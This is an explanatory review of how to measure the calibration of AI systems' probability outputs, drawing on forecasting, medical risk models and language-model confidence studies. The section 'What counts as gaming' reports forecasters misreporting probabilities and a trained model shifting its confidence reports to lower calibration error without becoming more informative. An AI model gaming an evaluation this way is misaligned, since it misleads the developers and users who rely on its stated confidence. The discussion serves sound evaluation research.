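# Measuring the calibration of AI systems that output probabilities, without rewarding gaming

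## What calibration is and what it leaves out

A probabilistic forecast assigns an event a probability between 0 and 1 before the forecaster learns whether it happens. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Meteorologists have made such forecasts for about a century, and AI systems now produce many of them. An image classifier outputs a probability for each label, a forecasting agent estimates the probability of an election result, and a chatbot may state how sure it is of its answer.

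A forecaster is calibrated if, for every probability p it uses, the event happens in a fraction p of the cases given that probability, or Pr(outcome = 1 | report = p) = p. In the usual example, if a forecaster announces a 70% chance of rain on many days, it should rain on 70% of them. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) uses this example and credits the statistician A. P. Dawid with proposing calibration as a desirable property of forecasts. Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) gives the same definition with a figure of 30%. Calibration is attractive to users because such forecasts "can be accepted at face value", as DeGroot and Fienberg wrote in *On Comparing Probability Forecasters* (1983).

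Calibration is a property of a group of forecasts, so a single forecast is neither calibrated nor miscalibrated. Suppose it rains on 60 of 200 days, all within the first 100. One forecaster gives a 60% chance of rain on each of the first 100 days and 0% on the rest. Another gives 30% on all 200. Both are calibrated, even though their forecasts differ by 30 percentage points every day. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, point out that the two sets of forecasts do not contradict each other because their percentages are averages over different sets of days.

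"Fraction" can also mean more than one thing. DeGroot and Fienberg distinguish the limiting frequency over an endless run of days, the frequency over the days observed, and an observer's own probability. The first two often differ. Even if a forecaster's 70% is exactly right in the long run, it may well rain on 66 or 73 of a particular hundred days with that forecast, so a calibrated forecaster seldom has a perfectly calibrated record.

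### What the probability refers to

For a classifier with two classes, calibration concerns a single event, such as whether a tumour is malignant. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes several kinds of calibration for classifiers with more classes. Suppose a classifier gives a photograph 60% for cat, 30% for dog and 10% for fox. Full calibration requires that, among all photographs with exactly those three numbers, 60% show cats, 30% dogs and 10% foxes. Classwise calibration considers each label separately, so 30% of the photographs given 30% for dog should show dogs, whatever their other two numbers. Confidence calibration considers only the largest number, so the top label should be right for 60% of the photographs where that number is 60%. Researchers usually report the error for confidence calibration, which is the weakest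 of the three.

When someone forecasts a future event, nobody can look up the outcome yet. *ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026) describes a benchmark built from questions on the prediction markets Polymarket and Kalshi. An agent reads the evidence available at a given time and reports a probability, and the outcome is recorded only after the market settles. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026), several AI systems are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The human side of that comparison is extrapolated from forecasts made in 2024.

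Stated confidence is the probability a language model writes out that its own answer is correct. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a response consists of a reasoning trace, an answer and a number c, and an automatic checker marks the answer right or wrong. In *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the model gives a letter from A to D and a number from 0 to 100, and a model that is purely guessing should give 25. Stated confidence differs from other forecasts in that the event being forecast depends on the model. Two classifiers shown the same scan forecast the same event, but two language models asked the same question may give different answers, and each model's confidence is about its own answer.

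### Accuracy and informativeness

Accuracy, the share of answers that are right, is separate from calibration. A model that gets only 30% of its answers right is still calibrated if it states 30% every time, while one that gets 90% right and always states 99% is overconfident. On the 200 multiple-choice questions of ConfidenceBench, the most accurate of 15 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, answered 82.7% correctly. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question answered 70.5% correctly but had almost the same Brier score (0.105 against 0.103). The Brier score is the mean squared difference between probability and outcome, so lower is better. Five of the models did worse than 0.1875, the average score for picking letters at random and stating 25% every time. ffrench-Constant and colleagues take these results as evidence that accuracy and calibration can diverge. The Brier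 score doesn't measure calibration alone, though, so the comparison is weaker evidence than it looks.

Calibration does not require any informativeness, which is how well the reports separate cases where the event happens from cases where it does not. A forecaster that always reports the base rate, the overall frequency of the event in the set of cases, is perfectly calibrated. DeGroot and Fienberg call such a forecaster "clearly useless" to anyone who already knows the base rate.

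*Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) gives an example in which it rains on odd days and stays dry on even ones. One forecaster says 100% on odd days and 0% on even days, another says 50% every day, and both are calibrated. The paper splits forecasting into two jobs, sorting the days into groups and assigning a probability to each group. Calibration measures only the second. A third forecaster, who says 75% on odd days and 25% on even days, sorts the days perfectly but assigns the wrong probabilities. This is a less serious failure than saying 50% every day, because a user who has seen enough of the record can read 75% as 100%, but no relabelling of a constant 50% can separate rainy days from dry ones.

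Language models can behave much like the constant forecaster, giving confidence close to the base rate whatever the question. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, compared models' stated confidence with the agreement among ten sampled answers to the same question. The models answered about 28% of the 842 questions correctly. Stated confidence had roughly half the calibration error of agreement (0.037 against 0.070), but was only half as good at separating right answers from wrong ones. It stayed close to the base rate, and in nine of ten combinations of model and question set, its calibrated version never rose above 50%. The models were small, with at most 7 billion parameters, so these figures should not be applied to current systems, but the mechanism does not depend on size.

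Calibration over a whole population also does not guarantee calibration within its subgroups. Gopalan and Hu describe a predictor of disease risk that is calibrated over the whole population but miscalibrated for patients with a certain medical history. If those patients are few, their miscalibration barely affects the overall figures, but a doctor treating one of them would still be wrong to trust the predicted risk.

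### The reliability diagram

A reliability diagram plots the observed frequency of an event against its reported probability. Each point represents a bin of forecasts with similar probabilities. Its horizontal position is the average reported probability in the bin, and its vertical position is the share of those cases in which the event happened. Points on the diagonal indicate calibration. Points below it show that the event happened less often than forecast, and points above it show that it happened more often. The survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) reproduces a table from 1920 in which the meteorologist Hallenbeck had already grouped 123 rain forecasts into ten bins this way.

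Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling, state a probability for each, and then try to settle them. After an audit, 87 problems remained. The following figures from their paper, *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, amount to a reliability diagram in numbers.

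| Stated probability | Problems | Average stated | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

Every point would lie far below the diagonal. The model solved nine problems, while its probabilities implied about 54. But the points would rise from left to right, except for the last, which is based on a single problem. A randomly chosen solved problem had a higher stated probability than a randomly chosen unsolved one about 71% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The 71% is a rough figure because there were only nine successes. The model is the opposite of the constant forecaster, in that it is badly calibrated but still of some use for deciding which problems to attack first.

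In a reliability diagram, the number of forecasts in each bin matters as much as the points. A forecaster that always gives the same probability can produce a single dot on the diagonal, which looks flawless. A good diagram therefore includes a histogram of the counts underneath.

### Two calibrated forecasters

An artificial example with 1,000 independent yes/no cases shows the difference exactly. Each case has a true probability drawn at random, with equal chances, from the ten values 5%, 15%, 25% and so on up to 95%. About 100 cases have each value, and the base rate is 50%, the average of the ten. Forecaster A reports the true probability of every case, while Forecaster B always reports 50%.

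A and B are both calibrated in the long-run sense. When A reports 85%, the event happens with probability 85%, and the same holds for A's other nine values. B always reports 50%, and the event happens with probability 50%. On a reliability diagram, A would have ten points along the diagonal and B would have one point in the middle, apart from random variation in the sample.

DeGroot and Fienberg give a precise sense in which A is better. One calibrated forecaster is at least as refined as another if someone with only the first one's reports could merge them or add random noise to produce calibrated forecasts with the same distribution as the second's. Averaging all of A's reports gives B's 50%, but nobody can recover A's reports from B's. The constant forecaster ranks lowest in this ordering, and one who always says 0% or 100% and is always right ranks highest. Many pairs in between can't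 be ranked. With a base rate of 50%, one calibrated forecaster might rule out rain on a tenth of days and say 56% on the rest, while another says 40% on half the days and 60% on the other half. Neither forecaster's reports can be turned into the other's in this way, and which forecaster a user should prefer depends on the decision at hand.

The example stipulates true probabilities, but in real cases an evaluator sees only outcomes, recorded as ones and zeros. Dawid doubted that "the true probability of rain tomorrow" means much, and preferred to treat a forecast as an estimate of the event itself. The stipulation is still useful because it fixes what a truthful forecaster would report, so we can ask whether a given measure scores that forecaster fairly. Outside the theory, a truthful forecaster is one that reports the probability it believes.

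### Batch and sequential settings

In the batch setting, the forecaster makes all its reports before it sees any outcome, and the outcomes are independent. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) uses this setting, which fits a classifier's test set or a fixed list of exam questions reasonably well. In the sequential setting, the forecaster learns each outcome before making the next report. Dawid had this setting in mind when he observed that a weather forecaster makes each day's forecast with all the earlier days to draw on. A truthful sequential forecaster therefore reports the probability of the next event given everything that has happened so far.

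Real evaluations fit these descriptions loosely. Tao and colleagues allow at most one question per real-world event, which helps keep the questions independent. But several of Khaitan and colleagues' conjectures were linked, with one argument settling two of them and another settling three.

Foster and Vohra showed in 1998 that a forecaster who sees the outcome after each forecast can guarantee calibration, whatever the weather, by using a randomised procedure that requires no knowledge of meteorology. *Calibeating Made Simple* (2026) concludes that calibration alone therefore cannot distinguish an expert from an uninformative procedure.

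### What counts as gaming

A calibration measure, or calibration error, is computed from reports and outcomes and measures how far a forecaster is from calibration. Gaming means lowering that error by changing the reports, the answers or the questions, without improving the forecaster's beliefs. A in the example above would be gaming if it began reporting 50% everywhere because 50% scored better. A forecaster who finds that it rains on only 40% of the days it had labelled 70%, and who says 40% on such days in future, is not gaming, because the new reports reflect what it has learned.

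Dawid's 1982 paper, which gave calibration its modern definition, already mentions a forecaster who tries to "cheat" by quoting probabilities that differ from his real assessments. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) also considers a forecaster who knows the true distribution and deliberately biases the forecasts. But the same reports can arise without any deliberate strategy, so Hartline and colleagues give two reasons to want a measure that is lowest, on average, for the true probabilities: it gives a self-interested forecaster no reason to lie, and it ranks the best model first when a developer compares several.

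Training can lower a model's calibration error without making its confidence any better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Wang and colleagues found this when they trained the model Qwen3-8B with a reward for correct answers minus a squared penalty for misplaced confidence. The model had shifted its reports among a few common values until its average confidence matched its accuracy. The reward did not favour this, because a squared penalty is smallest on average for honest confidence. Wang and colleagues attribute the result to the model's behaviour before training, which meant that it rarely reported low confidence and so rarely learned from doing so. Scarce data may have a similar effect. In *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025), a method that learned confidence from a small number of correctness labels reached a low calibration error but separated right answers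 from wrong ones poorly, apparently because its confidence stayed near the model's average accuracy.

Developers can also lower measured calibration error by choosing a different model, without changing any reported probabilities. Lu and colleagues compared saved versions of one image classifier and found that the link between the usual calibration error and predictive quality reversed when they went from 5 bins to 2,000. A developer who keeps the version with the lowest error may, in good faith, discard a more informative one.

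## What decisions lose when probabilities are miscalibrated

### The decision threshold

Suppose a user can either act on an AI system's answer or do nothing. Acting gains G if the answer is right and loses L if it is wrong, while doing nothing gains zero. If the answer is right with probability p, acting gains pG − (1 − p)L on average. This is positive when p exceeds L/(L + G), so the user should act only when p is above that threshold. If G is 1 and L is 4, the threshold is 80%.

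Suppose a user gains 1 by acting on a right answer, loses 4 by acting on a wrong one, and gets 0 by not acting. If the system reports 90% for a group of answers of which only 70% are right, a user who believes the report expects to gain 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 per action, but the actual average is 0.7 − 1.2 = −0.5. If the system reports 70% for answers that are right 90% of the time, the user doesn't act and misses an average gain of 0.5 each time. This loss is just as large but harder to notice, because nothing visibly goes wrong.

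A wrong probability does no harm if it falls on the same side of the threshold as the true one. For example, reporting 99% when the true probability is 85% leads to the same action. When the two fall on opposite sides, the loss per case is (L + G) times the distance between the true probability and the threshold, here 5 × 0.1. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) proves a similar result for AI agents that can pass a task upwards, showing that extra loss arises only where the estimated and true probabilities lead to different choices.

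Doing nothing often has consequences too. *The ACUTE Protocol* (Subramani, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) gives the general formula, in which G is the difference between acting and not acting when the answer is right, and L is the difference when it is wrong. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives a threshold for an agent that can hand a decision to a human. The threshold is 1 minus the ratio of the cost of the human's time to the cost of an error. If an error costs four times as much as asking, the agent should act when it is more than 75% confident. The paper also proves that if all the agent's estimates are off by the same amount, the expected cost rises with the size of that bias.

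### What calibration guarantees

One forecast may serve many users with different thresholds, and calibration protects all of them from swap regret, the extra payoff a user could have earned by consistently replacing one action with another, such as by leaving the umbrella at home on every day they took it. Foster and Vohra showed in the 1990s that forecasts are calibrated if and only if nobody who takes them at face value has any swap regret, whatever their payoffs. When forecasts are calibrated, the event happens in a fraction p of the cases reported at p, so the best action for a probability of p is also the best single action for that group.

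*Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a calibrated forecaster who predicts a 20% chance of rain on half the days and an 80% chance on the other half. Someone who takes an umbrella whenever the forecast exceeds 50% makes the right choice on 80% of days, and no other rule based on the forecast would do better.

The guarantee covers only the gains a user could make by interpreting the same reports differently. Forecasters A and B from the earlier example are both calibrated, so neither leaves a user with regret. But with the 80% threshold above, B's user sees 50% every time, never acts and earns nothing. A's user acts on the cases reported at 85% and 95%, gaining an average of 0.25 per case at 85% and 0.75 per case at 95%, and earns about 100 over the 1,000 cases.

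The expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between reported probability and observed frequency, limits the regret. Suppose all payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and the reports in some group are off by d. The user's estimate of what any action will earn is then off by at most d. At worst, the user overrates the chosen action by d and underrates the best one by d, so the loss is at most 2d. Averaged over all groups, swap regret is at most twice the ECE. In the worked case, the payoffs span 5 units and the gap is 20 percentage points, so the limit is 2 × 0.2 × 5 = 2, four times the actual loss.

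### Calibration Decision Loss

Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, argue that this slack is typical and that ECE often greatly overstates how much users lose from miscalibration. Their alternative, Calibration Decision Loss (CDL), is the largest increase in average payoff that a user could get from recalibrating the forecasts, across all decision problems with payoffs between 0 and 1. Like ECE, it is zero only for calibrated forecasts.

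In their example, it rains on 20% of the days with a 40% forecast and on 80% of the days with a 60% forecast, so the ECE is 0.2. Someone who takes an umbrella when the forecast is above 50% loses nothing, because each forecast is on the same side of 50% as the actual frequency of rain. A user with a different threshold may lose. If acting gains 3 when it rains and loses 7 when it doesn't, the threshold is 70%. This user doesn't act on the 60% days, though acting would have gained an average of 1 per day. CDL accounts for every such user, so it is above zero here.

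Hu and Wu prove that CDL lies between the square of the ECE and twice the ECE, so an ECE of 0.1 can mean a worst-case loss anywhere from 0.01 to 0.2. The loss can be near the low end when the errors are spread over many different probabilities. For example, if 10,000 forecasts are divided equally among 100 different probabilities, each off by ten percentage points, the ECE is 0.1. But in the umbrella decision, only forecasts within ten points of 50% can lead to a wrong choice, and most of those mistakes lose little because the true probability is also close to 50%. The average loss is at most about 0.02. A user with another threshold would be hurt only by the small set of forecasts near that threshold.

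Nobody can estimate CDL reliably from a finite sample. Bairaktari and colleagues consider a perfectly calibrated forecaster whose reports all lie between 1/3 and 2/3 and never repeat exactly. A user could therefore, in hindsight, replace each report with the actual outcome, so the measured loss is at least 1/9 however large the sample. If users round the reports before acting, many cases share each value, and users could gain less by revising their responses in hindsight. Bairaktari and colleagues propose a version of CDL that limits the swap regret of users who respond in roughly this way and can be estimated from a moderate sample. Qiao and Zhao (2025), in *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures*, partly solve the separate problem of finding a measure that has guarantees for decisions and also rewards honest reports.

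### Evidence from medicine

Doctors often treat patients whose predicted risk is above an explicit threshold, so miscalibration can change who gets treated. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, describe a comparison of two models of ten-year cardiovascular risk on 2 million British patients. The models ranked patients almost equally well. A patient who developed the disease had a higher predicted risk than one who did not about 77% of the time under QRISK2 and 78% under NICE Framingham. But QRISK2 was well calibrated, while NICE Framingham overestimated risk. At the usual threshold of 20%, doctors using QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, and doctors using NICE Framingham would select 206. A comparison based only on ranking would slightly favor NICE Framingham, despite its overestimates of risk.

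The choice of risk calculator has a similar effect in the United States, where the newer PREVENT equations are replacing the Pooled Cohort Equations. *Impact of PREVENT Cardiovascular Risk Equations on Statin Eligibility by Subgroup* applied both to 50,123 primary care patients at Vanderbilt. The average ten-year risk fell from 7.5% to 3.6%, and among the 36,430 patients not already taking statins, the number eligible fell by 78%. *External Validation of the American Heart Association PREVENT Cardiovascular Disease Risk Equations* (Scheuermann, Brown and colleagues, 2024) found the newer equations better calibrated for fatal events in a cohort representing the US population. These comparisons count treatment decisions, not the heart attacks or side effects that follow from them.

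Net benefit puts a value on those decisions. It is the share of patients who needed treatment and got it, minus the share treated needlessly multiplied by t/(1 − t), where t is the risk threshold for treatment. At a threshold of 20% the multiplier is 1/4, so four needless treatments cancel out one useful one. Hoessly (2026), in *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none*, shows that using a model is better than treating nobody exactly when the event rate among the patients it selects exceeds the threshold. If a model overstates risk enough, that rate falls below the threshold, and the clinic would do better to treat nobody.

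*Stratified Analysis of Patients Within the PSA Gray Zone* reports the net benefit of using a prostate cancer model to decide whom to biopsy. At a 30% risk threshold, following the model's estimates had a net benefit of 0.049, equivalent to finding about five cancers per 100 patients with no needless biopsies. If the model had overstated risk so much that every patient's estimate exceeded 30%, following it would have meant biopsying everyone, which had a net benefit of −0.088. Both figures come from the data used to build the model, and its benefit was limited in a validation set of 63 patients.

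Miscalibration can reduce a model's benefit to patients even when using the model is better than treating everyone or treating no one. Mishra, McClelland and colleagues, in *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores*, describe one such model that would help patients considerably more after recalibration.

### Evidence from language models

A language model that may decline to answer faces the same threshold. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gave models 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and a penalty for a wrong answer, and stated the penalty in the prompt. With a penalty of 4, the threshold is again 80%. The models hardly ever abstained, with penalties of up to 100. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions, all ten models scored between −0.52 and −0.86 when the penalty was 10 or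 more, after scaling for the size of the penalty. This is far below the 0 they would have scored by never answering.

The researchers then ignored the models' own choices and applied the correct threshold to their stated confidence. Every score improved, with GPT-5-mini's rising from −0.54 to −0.09, which means much of the loss came from models not acting on their stated confidence. But all ten scores remained below zero. With calibrated confidence, this rule could not lose points on average, because it answers only when the expected score is positive. Overconfidence therefore caused the remaining loss. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the size of these losses may differ for current ones.

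Stated confidence has some connection to behaviour. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that it helped predict when each of four models would abstain, even after allowing for a second measure of confidence. But a model can abstain more often when it is unsure and still fail to adjust to the stakes.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found both problems when they let eight models decide whether to act or ask a human, using records of real decisions such as loan approvals and hotel cancellations. Each model's confidence in its own accuracy, inferred from how often it asked, was too high in 66% of 304 combinations of model and condition. The models also behaved as if they had very different thresholds for acting. GPT-5-mini asked half the time when its accuracy was about 53%, while GPT-5-nano did so when its accuracy was about 91%. When the correct threshold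 was 75%, GPT-5-mini chose correctly between acting and asking 65% of the time. This rose to 87% when the prompt stated the costs and the model reasoned for longer. Better calibration alone would not have helped a model that applied the wrong threshold.

Subramani and colleagues measured how useful different confidence estimates were for deciding whether to trust a model's tool calls, using an expected utility score on which perfect knowledge scores 1. Averaged over six models, the model's own probability for its output scored 0.53. Two standard recalibration methods raised this to 0.78 and cut the calibration error from 0.22 to 0.02. Estimates based on the model's internal activations scored highest, at 0.88, even though their calibration error was higher, at 0.06. Recalibration was therefore enough to get most of the improvement from 0.53 to 0.88.

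Overconfidence could be harmful when models write code, but studies so far have not measured that harm. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (Siddiq, Rahman and Santos, 2026) tested 36,000 generated programs and found widespread overconfidence about their security, which became worse in realistic software projects. The study did not observe whether developers used the insecure code.

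### When calibration matters less

Some decisions need only a ranking. A clinic with 100 appointments can offer them to the 100 patients with the highest predicted risk, and doubling or halving every prediction would not change who gets one. Choosing which of Khaitan and colleagues' conjectures to try first also needs only a ranking. Choosing between models may also be fairly safe if they are miscalibrated to a similar degree. *A framework for quantifying net benefits of alternative prognostic models* found that poor calibration reduced each model's net benefit but barely affected the differences between such models.

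Users with enough local outcomes can also recalibrate the reports themselves. *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (2025) shows that swap regret equals the payoff gained by recalibrating, so in principle these users can recover the whole loss. Recalibrating is sometimes easy. *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model* describes a model for coronary aneurysms in Kawasaki disease that was trained on data with extra copies of rare cases. It predicted about 18 times as many aneurysms as occurred. Shifting all its predictions by one constant on the log-odds scale brought the predicted total into line with the observed total and left the ranking of patients unchanged. Hoessly notes that improving a model's ranking is much harder because it usually requires better predictors or a new model.

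Users may not need to recalibrate if they can tune a cut-off directly. Kotte (2026), in *UCCI*, studied 75,000 search queries from a photo management system. A small language model processed the queries and passed uncertain ones to a larger model that cost three times as much. Calibrating the small model's uncertainty reduced its ECE from 0.12 to 0.03, and at a fixed level of accuracy the system cost 31% less than using the large model for everything. Kotte concludes that engineering effort should go into calibration rather than tuning the cut-off. But tuning a cut-off on a different, uncalibrated score achieved about five sixths of the saving, and a cut-off on the raw version of the score Kotte calibrated saved slightly more than that. The calibration method never reverses the order of two scores, so any cut-off on the calibrated scores has an equivalent on the raw ones. The remaining difference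 must therefore come largely from how each method chose its cut-off.

All of this depends on having enough outcomes from the right population. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) set cut-offs for submitting answers to mathematics problems. Of the 36 cut-offs fitted on the target problems, 28 kept wrong submissions within the intended limit. Cut-offs carried over from other problems did worse, and for one small model they let through every valid answer. *Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor* (2026) reports a preregistered test in which a threshold fitted on 200 cases exceeded its intended error rate on new cases, although escalating the least confident cases still beat escalating at random. The system also misjudged the severity of a security incident with 100% confidence. Recalibration had contributed by turning high scores into exactly 1, where no threshold can catch an error.

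### Errors that averages hide

A model with a low average calibration error can still have a large error on the cases a user acts on, and the fewer those cases are, the larger that error can be. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration-Aware Uncertainty Cascades for Efficient Heterogeneous Model Collaboration*, prove that answers accepted above a confidence threshold are right at least as often as the threshold minus ε/q, where ε is the average calibration error and q is the share of answers accepted. With a 90% threshold and an average error of 3 points, accuracy is guaranteed to be at least 87% if every answer is accepted. If only the most confident tenth are accepted, the guarantee falls to 60%, because all the error might be in that tenth.

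Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out in an average. In DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's experiments, GPT-5-mini estimated its own accuracy at 80% on average, close to the true 78%. But it underestimated its accuracy by as much as 38 percentage points on some loan decisions and overestimated it by up to 27 points when judging whether comments were toxic. A company using the model for either task could not have detected these errors from the average.

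An agent's calibration can also change over the course of a multi-step task. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, followed four models through tasks of up to 50 steps and found that pooling all the steps hid overconfidence that appeared only late in a run. Even calibrated probabilities for each step do not determine how often whole runs succeed. If two steps each succeed 90% of the time, both succeed between 80% and 90% of the time, depending on how often their failures coincide.

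The older American risk equations overestimate cardiovascular risk in the population as a whole, which is a reason to replace them. Yet *PREVENT and PCE Models for Estimating ASCVD Risk Stratified by Statin Exposure* found that they were close to the observed risk for most patients who had not taken statins, while the newer equations underestimated it. These are the patients for whom doctors have to decide whether to start treatment. The underestimation may be worse for people with HIV. According to *Prediction of Cardiovascular Risk Among People with HIV Using the PREVENT Equations*, the newer equations predict a lower risk for them than the older ones do, and earlier data suggest that even the older ones underestimate it.

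## Choosing the questions, obtaining the probabilities and recording the outcomes

### What the number refers to

Before computing anything, an evaluator has to decide which event each probability describes. When a model answers a yes/no question and adds "80%", the number could be the probability of yes or the probability that the model's answer is right. These are the same if the model answered yes, but if it answered no, an 80% chance of being right is a 20% chance of yes.

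*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) describes KalshiBench, a benchmark built from questions on the prediction market Kalshi. Nel collected 1,531 questions, with at most two from any recurring series, and drew 300 that resolved over 46 days in October and November 2025. About 40% resolved to yes. Five models each answered yes or no, then gave their confidence that the answer was "yes" as a number from 0 to 100. They answered 64% to 69% of the questions correctly, but their expected calibration errors ranged from 0.12 to almost 0.40.

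A model that follows this instruction should give a number below 50 about as often as it answers no. Most of them didn't.

| Model | "No" answers | Numbers below 50 | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 191 | 177 | 0.120 |
| Qwen3-235B | 228 | 117 | 0.297 |
| Kimi-K2 | 211 | 70 | 0.298 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 204 | 42 | 0.284 |
| GPT-5.2-XHigh | 231 | 1 | 0.395 |

GPT-5.2-XHigh seems to have given its confidence in its own answer almost every time, rather than the probability of yes. That confidence averaged 80%, while 40% of the questions resolved to yes, and the gap between the two accounts for its whole calibration error. Its accuracy was 65%, so its confidence was about 15 points too high. The model was probably overconfident, but much less so than the published figure implies. Nel concludes from this result that extended reasoning makes calibration worse, but the data can't support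 that if the models were reporting different things. Asking only for the probability of yes, with no separate answer, would avoid the problem.

### Who decides what happened

A program can mark multiple-choice answers by comparing letters, but free-form answers and events in the world need a judge, often another language model. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge whether AI agents had completed their tasks, and its judgments agreed with those of human experts on 90% to 95% of a checked sample. The paper's lowest calibration error is 0.031, which is smaller than the 5% to 10% rate at which the judge disagreed with the experts.

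Even random mistakes by a judge distort measured calibration. Suppose a system gives 90% to 1,000 answers, 900 of them are right, and the judge gets 5% of its verdicts wrong. The judge then marks 855 of the right answers and 5 of the wrong ones as right, so the recorded accuracy is 86% and a perfectly calibrated system looks four points overconfident. At 10% confidence the same judge makes it look four points underconfident, and at 50% the mistakes cancel out.

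The outcomes of forecasting questions can also be recorded wrongly. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) cites an error rate of 1% to 5% when an automated search system resolves questions, and notes that Polymarket has repeatedly settled contracts wrongly or controversially. The paper shows that such errors can reward a forecaster for avoiding extreme probabilities. If 5% of outcomes are recorded wrongly, an event that is 99% likely will be recorded as having happened about 94% of the time, so a forecaster scores best by reporting 94%. Evaluators should have people check a random sample of verdicts, and publish separate error rates for accepted and rejected answers.

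### Reading a probability from the model's tokens

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. On a multiple-choice question, an evaluator can read off the probabilities of A, B, C and D and rescale them to add up to 100%. This takes almost no extra computation, but many commercial services don't reveal these probabilities.

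*Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent comparison of methods, covering 685,000 responses to science and mathematics questions from up to 20 openly available models. In most model families, token probabilities were worse after instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Many tuned models put nearly all the probability on one letter for almost every question. Recalibration can't help these models, just as it can't help a forecaster that always gives the same probability. Models trained to reason at length differed by developer. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 weighed several options in their reasoning and kept some probability on each, while gpt-oss and Magistral committed to one early.

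Obtaining a probability for a longer answer is even harder. Multiplying the token probabilities gives the probability of one exact wording, which shrinks as the text grows, whether or not the answer is right. Responses to GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, averaged about 2,400 tokens. If every token in a response of that length had a probability of 99.9%, the product would be about 9%. Claim-conditioned probability is meant to count only the alternative tokens that would change the meaning. But it still multiplies across the whole text, and Müller and colleagues got scores near zero for both right and wrong answers.

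### Asking the model

Stated confidence can be used with any system that can write a number, but models tend to write the same few numbers. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) reports that Qwen3-32B used only eight different values on a standard set of film-review sentences, and gave exactly 95% more than half the time. In Müller and colleagues' comparison, the stated confidence of instruction-tuned models had no visible relation to whether they were right. The gpt-oss models' stated confidence was somewhat better on the harder questions.

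Having so few values also makes methods hard to compare. One common test discards the least confident answers first and tracks how accuracy rises. If half the answers share the value 95%, there is no set order for discarding them, so the evaluator has to choose how to draw the curve across the gap. Merdjanovska and colleagues found that this choice alone could change the rank of one method, agreement between samples, from best to worst. They got finer values from the same model by averaging the confidence values it might have written, weighted by their token probabilities. For example, if a model has a 60% chance of writing 95 and a 40% chance of writing 85, the weighted confidence is 91%. This method needed no extra computation and did best in their fairer version of the test.

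A related method, P(True), shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is (A) true or (B) false, and uses the token probability of A as the confidence. It has the same weakness as other token probabilities. Many of the models that Müller and colleagues tested gave nearly 100% to almost everything.

### Agreement between repeated answers

An evaluator can also ask the same question several times and use the share of responses that reach the same answer as the probability. Of the four methods for long answers, Müller and colleagues found only this one to be well calibrated. They used ten samples per question, and the result held across models and subjects. Their summary comparison measures only how closely accuracy rises with confidence, so a method that was 20 points too high everywhere would get a perfect score, but their reliability diagrams also show good calibration. On the multiple-choice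 sets, they asked the model about each option separately, so the probability was of a correct verdict on one option rather than a correct choice among four. For the small models that Ghosh, Kumar and Garg tested, stated confidence had a lower calibration error than agreement between samples, but that was because it stayed near the base rate.

Agreement measures consistency, so a model that gives the same wrong answer ten times gets 100%. Müller and colleagues name two other ways it can fail. An ambiguous question may produce different answers that are all defensible, and grouping equivalent answers may split one answer in two or merge two different ones. Grouping is easy for letters and numbers but much harder for free text.

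Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, used a language model to group the answers and found a bias in the usual calculation. Suppose a model gives each of two answers half the time. In ten samples, one answer will usually lead by chance, and the leading answer's share averages 62%. Choosing the answer from one batch of samples and measuring its share in a second batch brings the average back to 50%. On three sets of open-ended questions and five commercial models, confidence measured on the second batch had a lower calibration error than stated confidence in a large majority of cases. This method needs more samples, and each one takes as much computation as an answer.

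### Classifiers trained on right and wrong answers

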